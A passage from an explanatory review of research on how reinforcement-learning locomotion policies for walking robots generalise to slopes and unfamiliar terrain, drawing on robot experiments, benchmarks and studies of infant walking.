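A separate experiment in the same paper tested friction directly by comparing the friction-randomized policy with one trained on the same variations in body properties but with the friction coefficient fixed at 1.0. On carpet, the two were hard to tell apart. On a wet vinyl sheet, chosen to imitate ice, the robot slipped and fell in three of ten forward-walking trials with the fixed-friction policy and in none with the friction-randomized policy. It slipped under both policies when walking backward. As in the slope result, a difference that was hard to see on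 an easy surface appeared on a harder one. But the margin is small. If both policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would occur with the fixed-friction policy about one time in ten. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 trials per task to distinguish policies whose success rates differ by less than 10 percentage points.

*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) cautions that intervals of this type leave out the variation between training seeds, which more trials of the same policies would not reveal. Naik and colleagues describe one policy for each kind of training. The nine falls therefore show that this particular unrandomized policy was bad at crossing the incline, but another seed might have produced a better one. Each additional policy would take only 11 minutes to train, although testing them all on sand would take longer. The experiment also used one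 model of robot on one incline, so the size of the effect may differ for other robots or angles.

### A very small biped on a gentle ramp

A robot trained only on flat ground does not always fall on a slope. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, published in November 2026, Singh and Makhabel worked with a simulated MicroDuck, a two-legged robot that is 25 centimetres tall and weighs about 800 grams. Its motors are so weak that four attempts to teach it to jump all failed to get it off the ground. This is the small robot mentioned earlier, which handled a 2.9-degree ramp after training only on flat ground. Singh and Makhabel mention the result in one sentence and do not report the number of trials or a steeper ramp on which the policy failed, so the steepest slope it could handle is unknown.

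They also trained policies on slopes from 2 to 10 degrees and ran an ablation that removed the gradual increase in steepness but kept everything else the same. Without the gradual increase, the total reward fell 34 percent, from 6.96 to 4.59, and the part of the reward for staying upright fell from 3.28 to 1.80. They conclude that a robot with such weak motors cannot learn to compensate for tilt unless the slopes get steeper gradually.

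The results don't fully support that conclusion. The ablation changed how training introduced the slopes, and did not compare slopes with flat ground. It also measured reward, which can rise while walking gets worse. When Singh and Makhabel removed the penalties for veering off a straight line, the total reward rose to 7.26 and the robot drifted sideways. Removing all the domain randomization cut the reward by 22 percent, although a simulator with fewer variations should be easier to master. Some of these differences may be due to luck, since each condition was apparently run only once.

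The two policies may also have earned their rewards on slopes of different steepness. In a terrain curriculum like the one Chen and colleagues use, a robot moves to steeper ground when it walks well and back to gentler ground when it does not. Singh and Makhabel report a final terrain level of 0.00 for their full training method, which suggests that its robots ended up on the gentlest slopes. If the robots without a curriculum were spread over the whole range up to 10 degrees, they would have earned less even if they walked equally well. Testing both policies on the same slopes and counting falls would show how much of the 34 percent comes from better walking.

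## The biped Cassie on slopes from 0 to 90 degrees

In *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025) looked for the angle at which a robot trained on flat ground begins to fall by tilting a simulated slope in small increments from level to vertical. Naik and colleagues tested their robot on only one incline, and Singh and Makhabel reported only one gentle ramp, so neither group found that angle.

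The team used Cassie, a two-legged robot with ten motorized joints. Some of its members were New York University psychologists who study how babies learn to walk, and the team recreated the psychologists' laboratory equipment in simulation: a slope, a drop-off, a gap and a bridge, each adjustable in difficulty. The team trained and tested Cassie in the same simulator and did not vary friction or body mass. A policy trained on flat ground therefore faced almost nothing new on the slope except the angle, whereas the robot in the *Moonyard* also had to cope with loose sand.

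### A frozen blind policy with a correction on top

The walking system has two layers. The lower layer is a blind policy trained only on flat ground. It receives the joint positions and velocities, the pelvis's orientation and rotation rate, the commanded velocity, and a clock signal that sets the rhythm of the steps. Crowley and colleagues froze this policy after training, so it did not change afterward.

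They trained a second network on top of the blind policy that also receives 600 ground heights from a grid 1 metre wide and 1.5 metres long in front of the robot. This network adds corrections to the blind policy's joint targets and can change the timing of the steps. All the sighted policies so start from the same flat-ground gait and differ only in the training that shaped their corrections. The design comes from *Learning Vision-Based Bipedal Locomotion for Challenging Terrain* (Duan, Pandit and colleagues, 2023), which used it to get a physical Cassie up stairs and onto a half-metre step.

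Crowley and colleagues trained the correction network under four kinds of training regime. An iteration in the table is one round of practice followed by an update of the network. The last column gives the angle at which the robot's average speed on the slope stopped rising.

| Policy | Terrain in training | Iterations | Speed on the slope peaks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Flat only | Trained beforehand | about 27° |
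| Standard | 3% flat, 7% hills, 20% ridges, 35% blocks, 35% stairs | 110,000 | about 20° |
| Multi-test | 25% each of slopes, drop-offs, bridges and gaps | 110,000 | about 20° |
| Combined | Half standard terrain, half test obstacles (12.5% slopes) | 110,000 | about 20° |
| Slope specialist | Slopes only | 20,000 | about 10° |

A specialist is a policy trained on one terrain, and each of the four obstacles had its own. In each slope test, Cassie started 3 to 3.5 metres from the edge, walked to it and went down a slope 1.5 metres long. The difficulty scale had 101 levels, so each level was 0.9 degrees steeper than the last, and the robot made 50 attempts at each.

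### What happens as the slope steepens

Gravity pulls a robot forward when it walks downhill, so it risks going too fast. With the blind policy, Cassie went faster as the slope steepened, up to about 27 degrees, where the downhill pull is 45 percent of the robot's weight. Beyond that angle it failed. Friction doesn't explain the limit, because the sighted policies got the same robot down steeper slopes.

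With the standard, multi-test and combined policies, speed also rose with the angle, but only up to about 20 degrees. On steeper slopes the robot braked, and it went more slowly as the angle increased. With the slope specialist, it began to brake at about 10 degrees.

In the worked example, a robot with a fixed gain k goes faster with every degree of downhill slope, however large k is. Cassie's speed rises and then falls, which means that it brakes on steep ground by moving differently, not just by correcting its speed more strongly.

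All the sighted policies succeeded more often than the blind policy on slopes, and the specialist did best, but success did not always mean walking. On steeper slopes the specialist's speed rose a second time because the robot was slipping, then fell again as it began to jump. A 1.5-metre slope at 45 degrees drops more than a metre, and Crowley and colleagues note that a physical Cassie would have needed repairs after such descents. They randomized the difficulty during training. If every level was equally likely, the specialist trained on slopes steeper than 45 degrees half the time, which may be why it learned to jump.

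The slope is also very short. Duan and colleagues say half a metre is about 60 percent of Cassie's leg length, so the 1.5-metre slope is less than two leg lengths long. At the 0.8 metres per second used in training on the obstacles, the robot crosses it in a few steps and under two seconds. A robot that gains speed throughout may reach level ground before it loses its balance. In the worked example, a robot with k = 0 that starts down a 27-degree slope at 0.8 metres per second would reach about 3.3 metres per second after 1.5 metres. On a long hill, it would eventually reach 7.5 metres per second.

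The 27-degree limit is therefore probably higher than the blind policy could manage on a real hillside. Wang and colleagues' baseline, which also trained on level ground, reached only 5 degrees in a ten-second test. They used a different robot, so the length of the test accounts for only part of the difference.

### Why failure can come at a threshold

In the worked example, the speed error grows smoothly with the slope. A legged robot's success rate may not change as smoothly, because the robot either gets a foot in front of its body in time or falls.

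How sharply a robot's success rate drops as a slope steepens depends on how much its performance varies between attempts, compared with the effect of each extra degree. In an invented example, a robot falls whenever its speed exceeds 1.5 metres per second. Its average speed rises by 0.03 metres per second for each degree of slope and reaches that limit at 27 degrees. Its speed varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second. At 20 degrees, the average is 1.29 metres per second, about four standard deviations below the limit, so the robot almost never falls. Between 24 and 30 degrees, its success rate drops from about 98 percent to about 2 percent. If its speed varied six times as much between attempts, the same drop would be spread from 7 to 47 degrees, and the success rate would decline gradually.

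If the success rate declines steadily as the slope steepens, tests at 10 and 20 degrees can help predict failures at 30, but if it drops at a threshold, the robot may pass those tests perfectly. The robot's speed is more informative then, because it climbs towards the limit well before the robot starts to fall. Crowley and colleagues saw the blind policy losing control of its speed on slopes that it still survived.

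A group average can also hide thresholds. In *Learning to Move*, a review of research on infant locomotion, Adolph (2008) describes a hypothetical infant whose success at walking down slopes falls from 100 percent at 20 degrees to zero at 24. In an experiment with real 12-month-olds, *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific*, Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2008) found that the steepest slope a new walker could manage ranged from 4 to 24 degrees. The average success rate of such a group declines gradually as slopes get steeper, even if every infant has a sharp limit. The researchers therefore first found each infant's limit, by making the slope steeper after successes and gentler after failures, and then tested the infant on slopes set relative to that limit.

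Policies trained with different random seeds might vary just as much. Crowley and colleagues describe one policy for each regime, so 27 degrees is the limit of one blind policy. The measurement is fairly precise for that policy. If a robot succeeds in all 50 attempts at an angle, its true failure rate there is unlikely to exceed 7 percent, compared with 28 percent for the ten trials without a failure in the sand.

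### Four obstacles or one

In this comparison, more training on slopes did not lead to better performance on them. The multi-test policy spent a quarter of its 110,000 iterations on slopes, the equivalent of 27,500 iterations, while the specialist trained on them for 20,000. Yet the multi-test policy did worse on slopes than the specialist and hardly better than the standard policy, which had never trained on the test slope.

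The standard policy did worse than the specialist, which supports Crowley and colleagues' conclusion that skill carries over poorly from one terrain to another, even between terrains as alike as hills and slopes. But it matched policies that had practised on the test slope itself, so it must have learned something useful from hills, stairs and ridges. It may have had little chance to learn more, since hills made up 7 percent of its practice. Its training terrain copies that of Duan and colleagues, who list no steepness for the hills, so it may never have met a 20-degree descent. It also had to learn to turn and step sideways, while the policies trained only on test obstacles practised nothing but walking straight ahead.

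The multi-test result is harder to explain, since that policy had both the right terrain and plenty of practice. Crowley and colleagues suggest that the variety of obstacles interfered with learning. One network has to handle all four, and an update that improves its behaviour on one can worsen its behaviour on another, a problem that also affects other multi-terrain policies. Slopes and gaps may conflict in this way, because the height grid shows the ground dropping away ahead in both cases, but the robot should slow down on a slope and launch itself across a gap. The results on gaps fit this account. The multi-test policy crossed them no better than the blind policy did, although the gap specialist, which used the same kind of network, learned to cross them.

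Crowley and colleagues also suggest that the mixed policies may have needed a larger network or more training. Their experiment can't separate these possibilities from interference. The specialists' results show that the network is large enough for one obstacle, but not whether it is large enough for all four. And because they tested each policy at only one point in its training, it is unclear whether the multi-test policy was still improving after 110,000 iterations. Repeating the multi-test regime with a larger network, and testing the policy at intervals during training, would help separate these explanations. It would also help to test the slope specialist on the other obstacles to see how much its narrow training hurt its performance there, since Crowley and colleagues report each specialist's results only on its own obstacle.

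Varied training can also help, as Adolph's group had earlier found with simulated soccer robots. *Variety Wins* (Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues, 2018) compared a team trained on the winding, stop-and-start paths that infants take around a playroom with teams trained on straight lines, circles or squares. The team trained on infant paths won 2,888 of its 4,000 matches and lost 75. But soccer is full of turns and sudden stops, which a robot trained on straight lines has never practised, so the varied paths brought training closer to the test. The robots also shared a hand-designed gait, and training tuned only 25 of its settings. Cassie's multi-test policy also trained on the test slope, but it had to learn several different ways of moving at once.

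### Slowing down before the edge

The remaining cause that Crowley and colleagues suspect is the reward, which is higher when the robot keeps to its commanded speed. The reward cannot explain the specialist's advantage, because every policy trained with the same one. It even encourages braking on the slope. If gravity has pushed the robot to 1.2 metres per second and the command is 0.8, slowing down brings it closer to the command. Duan and colleagues also ended a training episode whenever the robot went more than 1 metre per second over its commanded speed. If Crowley and colleagues kept that rule, the robot would have lost the rest of its reward in a runaway descent.

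Before the slope, by contrast, the robot is already moving at the right speed, so slowing down lowers its reward immediately and raises the total only if it prevents enough trouble later. Cassie hardly slowed down. In one comparison, its speed over the last two steps before an obstacle was 0.83 metres per second at the lowest difficulty and 0.76 at half difficulty, both within about 5 percent of the command. It had the information it needed to slow down, since the height grid reaches almost two seconds ahead at that speed.

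The slope specialist did change the position of its last footstep in advance, placing it closer to the edge when the slope was steeper. The three policies with mixed training did the same at drop-offs, where the distance shrank from 15 to 8 centimetres, and at gaps, but not at slopes. These three policies may therefore have braked on slopes in reaction to the tilt underfoot, although Crowley and colleagues say they cannot tell.

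Infants with a few months of walking experience slow down before they reach a steep slope. Gill, Adolph and Vereijken (2009), in *Change in action*, tested 15-month-olds on an adjustable walkway with a 91-centimetre slope. In the last 61 centimetres of level ground, the infants took about seven steps if the slope ahead was steep for them and two or three if it was shallow. They also walked down slopes above 4 degrees more slowly, averaging roughly 0.27 metres per second, compared with 0.43 on gentler ones. Cassie, by contrast, sped up until the slope reached at least 10 degrees.

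Infants have to learn this caution. In the experiment with 12-month-olds, half the infants had been walking for about five weeks. On slopes 10 degrees steeper than they could manage, these new walkers tried to walk down in 75 percent of trials, and an experimenter had to catch them. At 50 degrees they still tried in 58 percent of trials, and in almost half the trials in which their mothers urged them not to. Experienced crawlers of the same age tried to crawl down in 15 percent and 2 percent of the corresponding trials. The new walkers had nearly as much crawling experience, but it did not help them when they walked. *Learning to Move* describes infants who refused a 36-degree slope on hands and knees and moments later tried to walk down it. Like the robot that fell on the sand, they sensed the slope but had no suitable response to it when walking.

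*Learning in the Development of Infant Locomotion* (Adolph, 1997) followed infants from their first week of crawling until several weeks after they began to walk, and concluded that they learned to cope with slopes from everyday travel over level floors at home. This doesn't necessarily contradict the robot results, because a toddler's level floor offers much more varied practice than a simulator's. *Learning to Move* estimates that 14-month-olds take more than 2,000 steps and fall 15 times an hour, and they do so among toys and furniture, in bodies that keep growing.

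It is less clear whether practice on slopes adds anything for infants. Gill and colleagues gave some infants eight extra sessions on the walkway, about 1,380 steps on slopes in all, and gave a control group none. Over three weeks, the steepest slope the infants could walk down rose from 22 to 28 degrees on average, and both groups improved equally. Crowley and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such practice does not teach infants to adjust in advance. Gill and colleagues are more cautious, because the control group had already made a few dozen descents in its first session, which may have been enough practice, and most infants were adjusting their steps before the edge from the start.

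Adolph explains the infants' flexibility as "learning to learn". They learn how to find out whether they can keep their balance, such as by stopping at the edge or feeling the surface with a foot, and these methods work on unfamiliar ground. Crowley and colleagues think this is probably why babies do better than their robot. Their experiment does not test the idea, because the infants also had choices that Cassie lacked. A baby at the top of a steep slope can sit down and slide, or stay where it is, while Cassie had to walk straight ahead at a fixed speed, even when the slope was vertical. Crowley and colleagues propose relaxing that requirement in future work, which would show whether the robot can learn to slow down before the edge when doing so no longer reduces its reward.

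## Simulated walkers that work only near the path they practised

In 2017, before the falls of Cassie and the robot on the sand, Rajeswaran and colleagues found a similar weakness in the simulated walkers that researchers used to compare reinforcement learning algorithms. The policies earned high returns and produced convincing movement, but a small push could make a walker fall, even though the ground was flat and the simulator was unchanged.

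### High scores from simple policies

The original question was whether the standard tasks needed neural networks. The simplest alternative was a linear policy, which sets each motor's torque to a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. The rule in the worked example, u = k₀ + k(v* − v), is a linear policy with one observation. A second alternative passed the observations through sine functions with fixed random settings before taking the weighted sum, so it could represent curved relationships.

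| Simulated body | Linear policy | Sine-based policy | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker (two legs) | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The figures in the table are returns, and those for the neural networks come from earlier published runs. The linear policy's return was within 14 percent of the network's on every body, and the sine-based policy had a higher return than the network on every body except the ant.

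Simple policies were enough partly because the tasks required so little. Every episode started from nearly the same posture, and for most of the bodies it ended as soon as the robot fell. The policies therefore practised in a narrow range of states, and most never had to get up after a fall. Rajeswaran and colleagues called these policies "trajectory centric", meaning that they are good only in the states they tend to visit during training.

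### The walking cycle

In a steady gait, the robot's state, meaning the angles and speeds of all its joints, repeats with every stride. Plotted, it traces a closed loop that engineers call a limit cycle. The states a trained walker visits lie in a thin tube around that loop.

A simple model shows what happens near the loop. Let e be the robot's distance from the loop, measured once per stride. Close to the loop, a good policy shrinks this distance by a constant factor ρ:

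eₙ₊₁ = ρ eₙ

With ρ = 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to about 6 percent of its original size after four strides. Outside the tube, where training has not shaped the policy's corrections, ρ may be greater than 1, in which case errors grow with each stride until the robot falls.

In the same model, a push adds w to the distance once, after which the distance decays, whereas a slope adds w on every stride. On a slope, the distance therefore settles at w / (1 − ρ), which is 2w for ρ = 0.5 and 5w for ρ = 0.8. A robot can therefore survive a single push of size w but still leave the tube on a slope that disturbs each stride by the same amount.

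### Varied starts and push tests

To widen the tube, Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the tasks. In some episodes the walker started lying on the ground, so the policy had to learn to get up as well as to walk. They also removed the rule that ended an episode at a fall, and gave the hopper and walker a new reward:

forward speed − 3 × (height error of the torso)² − 0.1 × (size of the action)²

A robot on the ground now lost reward until it stood up, because its torso was low. Some robots also became heavier or weaker, so the tasks were harder to solve by force.

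They then compared three kinds of training: one with the early ending, one without it and with nearly identical starts, and one with varied starts. In the test, a force pushed the walker or hopper along its direction of travel for half a second, and the score was the distance it covered. For a simulated swimmer, the test instead turned its heading by up to 90 degrees. Training had included no such disturbances, so any ability to recover had to come from the states each policy had visited. Varied starts were important for the best results. The paper plots these distances but does not list them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

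Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) later measured the same weakness in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*. They trained 160 agents, ten with each of four algorithms on each of four bodies. Each agent then had to take over in the middle of another agent's successful run and continue for 500 steps without falling. The body, the ground and the physics stayed the same, and the other agent could nearly always continue from the same state, so recovery from that state was usually possible.

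The table gives failure rates for PPO and for soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

| Simulated body | PPO, from its own states | PPO, from another PPO agent's states | SAC, from its own states | SAC, from another SAC agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
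| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Humanoid agents that differed only in their random seed had each learned to hold the upper body in a different fixed posture. When one agent took over from another, it had to bring the body back to its own posture without losing balance. The four-legged ant rarely fell, whatever state the new agent inherited. A policy for a stable body can be just as narrow, but the narrowness is less likely to cause a fall.

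Varied starting states helped here too. Lan and colleagues started some of the new SAC agents' training episodes from states that other trained agents had reached. When these states came from only one agent, the humanoid's failure rate on SAC states rose from 38 to 56 percent, possibly because the new agent overfitted to that agent's gait. When they came from eight agents, the rate fell to 11 percent.

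Their second method restarts some episodes from states that the agent reached earlier in training, so it needs no other agents. It chooses states from which the agent once did well but now expects a low return. This cut the humanoid's failure rate to 5.8 percent, with the same three million steps of practice and no loss of ordinary return. An agent's gait changes as it learns, so the states it reached earlier provide much of the variety. On the hopper, however, states from 16 other agents worked better, with a failure rate of 2.6 percent compared with 9.8 percent using the agent's own states.

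An SAC agent predicts its future reward, and these predictions gave some warning of falls. For the humanoid, they averaged about 590 in its own states, 305 in inherited states that it survived and 103 in those where it fell. The predictions for the last two groups overlap considerably, so a low prediction would be an unreliable sign of a fall.

### Flat ground against hurdles

In all of these experiments, the walkers still started on level ground. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, included slopes in their tests for *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*. They trained a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot on either a flat course or a course of hurdles, then tested both kinds of policy under four changes absent from training: different friction, rubble, altered motor strength, and ground that tilted up or down.

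Both policies received the height of the terrain around them as input. For the two-legged walker, this was 50 height readings, from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres ahead. But the incline in the test did not appear in these readings, so both policies had to handle it with no information about it from the readings.

Heess and colleagues found that hurdle training tended to make the policies more robust, with "a notable advantage in some cases", which implies little or no advantage in others. They chart the normalised returns without giving numbers, and they tested representative policies rather than a large number of seeds. The results support a trend, but they don't show how many more degrees of slope a policy can handle after training on hurdles.

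The reward is unlikely to explain the difference. At each step, the two-legged walker earned 10 points for every metre per second of forward speed, and at most half a point for an upright torso. Tilting the torso by 10 degrees to match a slope would reduce the reward by less than 0.01 points. The height term measured the torso's height above the walker's own feet, which works equally well on a slope. Unlike the rewards with heavy tilt penalties, this one depends very little on the ground being level, so it gave the flat-trained policies little reason to resist tilting with the slope.

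A more likely explanation is that hurdles widen the range of states the robot visits. A robot that jumps a hurdle lands at different speeds and angles and has to regain its gait each time. It also has to lift its feet higher and push off harder than on a flat course. Both skills could help on an incline, although the experiment does not separate their effects.

### Measuring the gap

These experiments showed that the standard scores missed something. To measure what they missed, researchers needed test conditions separate from the training conditions, as is usual elsewhere in machine learning. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, did this with random seeds. Each seed fixed the start of an episode. They trained on one set of seeds, tested on 100 others, and defined the gap as

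average return on training seeds − average return on test seeds

In one of their tasks, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box whose position depends on the seed. Returns are negative, and closer to zero is better. The arm averaged −101 on the test seeds after training on one seed, −53 after training on five, and −50 after training on 100. When there were five boxes and the policy had to aim for a particular one, even 100 training seeds left a gap.

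Training on more seeds helped less when the test conditions also changed. Adding noise with a variance of 0.2 to the observations lowered the return of the 100-seed policy from −50 to −94, close to the −99 that the one-seed policy received without noise.

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies on changes to the robot itself by varying the motor power, torso density and joint friction of the half-cheetah and hopper. The default version kept all three fixed, the random version drew them from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version drew them from just outside that range. For the hopper, the default power was 0.75, the random range was 0.60 to 0.90, and the extreme values were 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10. An episode counted as a success if the robot travelled 20 metres.

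With PPO, the half-cheetah succeeded in 97 percent of episodes when trained and tested on the default version, and 95 percent when trained and tested on the random version. Its success averaged 39 percent across the three pairings in which the test version was wider or more extreme than the training version. The hopper's corresponding rates were 86, 40 and 10 percent. Domain randomization therefore worked for the half-cheetah within the range it trained on and much less well beyond it, while the hopper struggled even within that range.

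Varied training also changed the gait. Packer and colleagues saw half-cheetahs trained on the random and extreme versions lean forward and take shorter, stiffer steps. These robots moved more slowly but could recover after landing on their faces. The default version rewarded speed and nothing disturbed the robots, so training on it did not favour this gait.

Unfamiliar conditions can be easier than familiar ones. In another task, driving a car up a hill, PPO scored 90 percent on the unfamiliar versions and 84 percent on the familiar range. Many of the extreme settings combined a light car with a strong engine, which made the hill easy to climb. The size of a shift is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will hurt performance unless its direction is also known.

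### More practice, worse results elsewhere

*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) includes the test closest to a steady slope, in which wind pushes the robot with a constant horizontal force. Added to gravity, this force tilts the total pull on the robot relative to the ground, much as a slope does. A force equal to a tenth of the robot's weight corresponds roughly to a slope of 6 degrees, whose tangent is about 0.1. The return of a standard walker policy fell quickly as the wind or the robot's mass moved away from the training values, although changes in mass reduced it more over the ranges tested.

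They also drew mass, wind, friction and gravity at random for each test episode. For a PPO walker trained without variation, the average return fell from 3,725 to 3,229 with a moderate spread and to 2,462 when the spread was doubled. Training with the moderate spread did not help. The walker's returns were then 3,418 without variation, 2,985 with the moderate spread and 2,468 with the doubled spread. Training with noisy actions did help, raising the return under noisy actions from 2,096 to 3,044. Each figure is an average over 12 policies with different seeds, which reduces the effect of any single lucky run.

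A robot can keep improving in training and still fall when conditions change. At first, the walker's training return and its score under changed conditions rose together. With further practice, the policy began to overfit, but an engineer watching only the training return would have had no reason to stop training.

Zhao and colleagues went further and argued that choosing the algorithm with the highest training return often selects the least robust one. They compared seven variants of PPO on five tasks under four kinds of change, and found a negative correlation between training return and test score in 18 of the 20 combinations. For changes in mass, wind, friction and gravity, the correlation was −0.42 for the walker and −0.48 for the half-cheetah. With only seven variants, though, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Only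 three of the 20 reached that threshold, all for noise in observations or actions. There is good evidence that a high training return does not guarantee robustness, but weaker evidence that it predicts fragility.

### Whether a smaller network helps

The linear policies of 2017 are evidence that a smaller network would not solve this problem, even though it can fit its training conditions in fewer ways than a large one. Those policies had far fewer adjustable numbers than the networks, yet the same narrow training made them trajectory-centric. The policy in the worked example had only two adjustable numbers and could still slide backwards on a slope. The theorems of Razin and colleagues also concern linear controllers.

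Direct comparisons of small and large networks have given mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found that networks with 16 units per layer often generalized better than networks with 64, but not consistently across tasks and types of change. Packer and colleagues found that the A2C algorithm succeeded in 64 percent of unfamiliar cases with a small network and 61 percent with a much larger one that had a memory.

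A policy can also be too simple. On the modified walker task, the linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than the network's or the largest sine-based policy's. Zhang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to argue for linear policies on tasks with highly complex dynamics.

With suitable training, though, a linear policy can handle slopes. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains* used one with only 220 adjustable numbers to control a simulated four-legged robot. The robot trained on slopes of up to 11 degrees, facing uphill, sideways and at angles between, and it walked robustly on varied slopes. The policy also relied on conventional engineering. It received an estimate of the slope, calculated from the positions of the feet, and it only adjusted the path of each foot, while a separate controller worked out the joint angles. A policy's size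 limits the behaviours it can represent, but which of these it learns depends on its training conditions and what it observes.

### The same weakness in a 2025 benchmark

Since these studies, pushing the robot during training has become routine for designers of walking robots. However, Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that pushes on level ground do not prepare a robot for steeper slopes.

Testing has also become more systematic. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which a user can disturb the observations, actions or environment, at any step or only occasionally. The disturbance can occur throughout training or only in testing, as a ramp does for a robot trained on flat ground.

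PPO and SAC still degraded quickly on the half-cheetah as noise in the observations or actions increased, and they degraded most when the noise appeared only in testing. Methods designed for robustness also had trouble. One of them, built to cope with changing dynamics, did significantly worse than under fixed conditions when gravity and wind varied for the ant, or when the hopper's torso and foot changed length, even though these changes were present during training.

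## Training on one terrain and testing on another

A cross-test changes the ground, which most of the benchmark tests kept the same while varying the robot, the noise or the wind. Researchers train a specialist policy on each of several terrains, test every policy on every terrain, and put the success rates in a table with policies as rows and terrains as columns. The diagonal cells show how well each policy does on the terrain it was trained on, and the rest of its row shows how well that skill transfers to the others. The table need not be symmetric, because a policy trained on rough ground may walk well on a floor while one trained on a floor falls on rough ground.

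### Five tasks for one four-legged robot

*Multi-Task Simulation for Evaluating Generalization under Dynamic Task Execution* (Georgieva, 2026), a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, reports a cross-test on a simulated Unitree Go2, the model of robot that fell on the sand. Each of the five tasks paired a type of ground with a range of commands. Two tasks used flat ground. In one, the robot only had to walk forward, at 0.35 to 1 metre per second, and in the other it also had to walk backward and sideways and to turn. The rough-ground task used the same full range of commands. The stair task, with steps of 4 to 16 centimetres, required only forward walking, and the gap task, with gaps of up to 20 centimetres, required mostly forward walking. All the policies received 187 readings of ground height, so none was blind.

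An episode counted as a success only if the robot did not fall and stayed close to its commanded velocity for most of the episode. The limits were tighter on easy ground. The robot had to stay within 0.2 metres per second of the command for 85 percent of the episode on the flat forward task, but only within 0.45 metres per second for 65 percent on gaps. Georgieva trained each specialist three times with different seeds and tested every copy for at least 1,024 episodes per task. The table gives average success rates in percent.

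| Policy trained on | Flat, forward | Flat, all directions | Rough, all directions | Stairs, forward | Gaps, mostly forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, forward | 98.7 | low | at most 33 | low | low |
| Rough, all directions | 100 | 98 | 96.6 | about 8 | 32 |
| Stairs, forward | 92 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 | 33 |
| Gaps, mostly forward | 98 | at most 25 | at most 32 | low | 89.9 |
| All five tasks | 99.5 | 92.3 | 95.6 | 64.2 | 37.4 |

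The "at most" entries follow from the fall rates, since an episode with a fall cannot be a success. "Low" marks transfer that Georgieva describes as poor. Another specialist, trained on flat ground with commands in all directions, scored 96.5 percent on the task it was trained for and could also do the forward task.

The flat forward specialist could do almost nothing except its own task, and on rough ground it fell in 67 percent of episodes. The rough-ground task also included sideways and backward commands, which this specialist had never practised, so the all-directions flat specialist gives a cleaner comparison. It had practised every command in the rough-ground task, yet it fell in 84 percent of episodes. Practising more commands on flat ground evidently did not prepare it for uneven ground.

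Transfer in the other direction was nearly complete. The rough-ground specialist scored slightly higher on both flat tasks than the specialists trained on them, but the differences were no larger than the usual spread between seeds. Part of the rough-ground specialist's accuracy may come from the reward, because Georgieva gave velocity matching twice as much weight on rough ground as on flat.

The stair specialist scored 92 percent on flat forward walking and under 1 percent on both tasks with sideways commands. On flat ground with sideways commands, it fell in 41 percent of episodes, so more than half the time it stayed upright but didn't follow its commands. If the test counted only falls, the policy would score 59 percent on this task instead of 0.5 percent.

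### When hard terrain prepares a robot for easy terrain

Georgieva finds a "consistent hard-to-easy asymmetry" in the table: policies trained on harder terrain are more likely to cope with easier terrain than the reverse. If this held generally, engineers could train only on the hardest ground they expect. *Learning Transferability* (2026) found the same pattern in an experiment with four-legged robots on staircases. Policies trained on straight, L-shaped or spiral stairs succeeded only about 1 to 2 percent of the time on U-shaped stairs, while the policy trained on U-shaped stairs did better on straight and L-shaped ones.

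The stair specialist in Leiden is an exception to the rule. Flat ground is easier than stairs by any ordinary standard, but the specialist failed there when commanded to step sideways, because it had only been trained to walk forward.

The gap specialist is a stronger example because Georgieva started its training from the all-directions flat specialist, which could already walk in every direction on flat ground. After training on the harder gap terrain, where nearly all the commands were to move forward, it fell in 75 percent of episodes on the original flat task.

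Terrain difficulty can be misleading even when the commands stay the same. Tidd (2023), in *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain*, reprints an experiment from *Guided Curriculum Learning for Walking Over Complex Terrain* (2020). A simulated biped with a depth sensor learned a separate policy for each of five terrains, which became harder in ten steps during training. Each policy then attempted a course of seven obstacles in a row at four levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of the course each policy covered.

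| Terrain, from easiest to final level | Easiest | Two levels below final | Final | Two levels above final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps, 10 to 100 cm long | 45.3 | 15.4 | 72.3 | 11.5 |
| Hurdles, 13 to 38 cm high | 24.5 | 62.3 | 58.5 | 32.5 |
| Stepping stones, 4 to 40 cm apart | 12.5 | 87.4 | 60.5 | 26.7 |
| Stairs, 1.7 to 17 cm high | 88.1 | 80.2 | 57.6 | 50.5 |
| Curved flat path | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

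The robot covered 72 percent of a course of one-metre gaps and only 15 percent of a course of 80-centimetre gaps, which suggests that it had learned one particular jump. By contrast, it did better on easier versions of the stairs and the curved path.

The robot encountered the easy versions only at the start of training, while artificial forces held up its body and moved its joints. The researchers began to withdraw those forces only after the terrain had reached its final level, so the robot never practised on a small gap without help. To address this, they suggest training on several difficulties instead.

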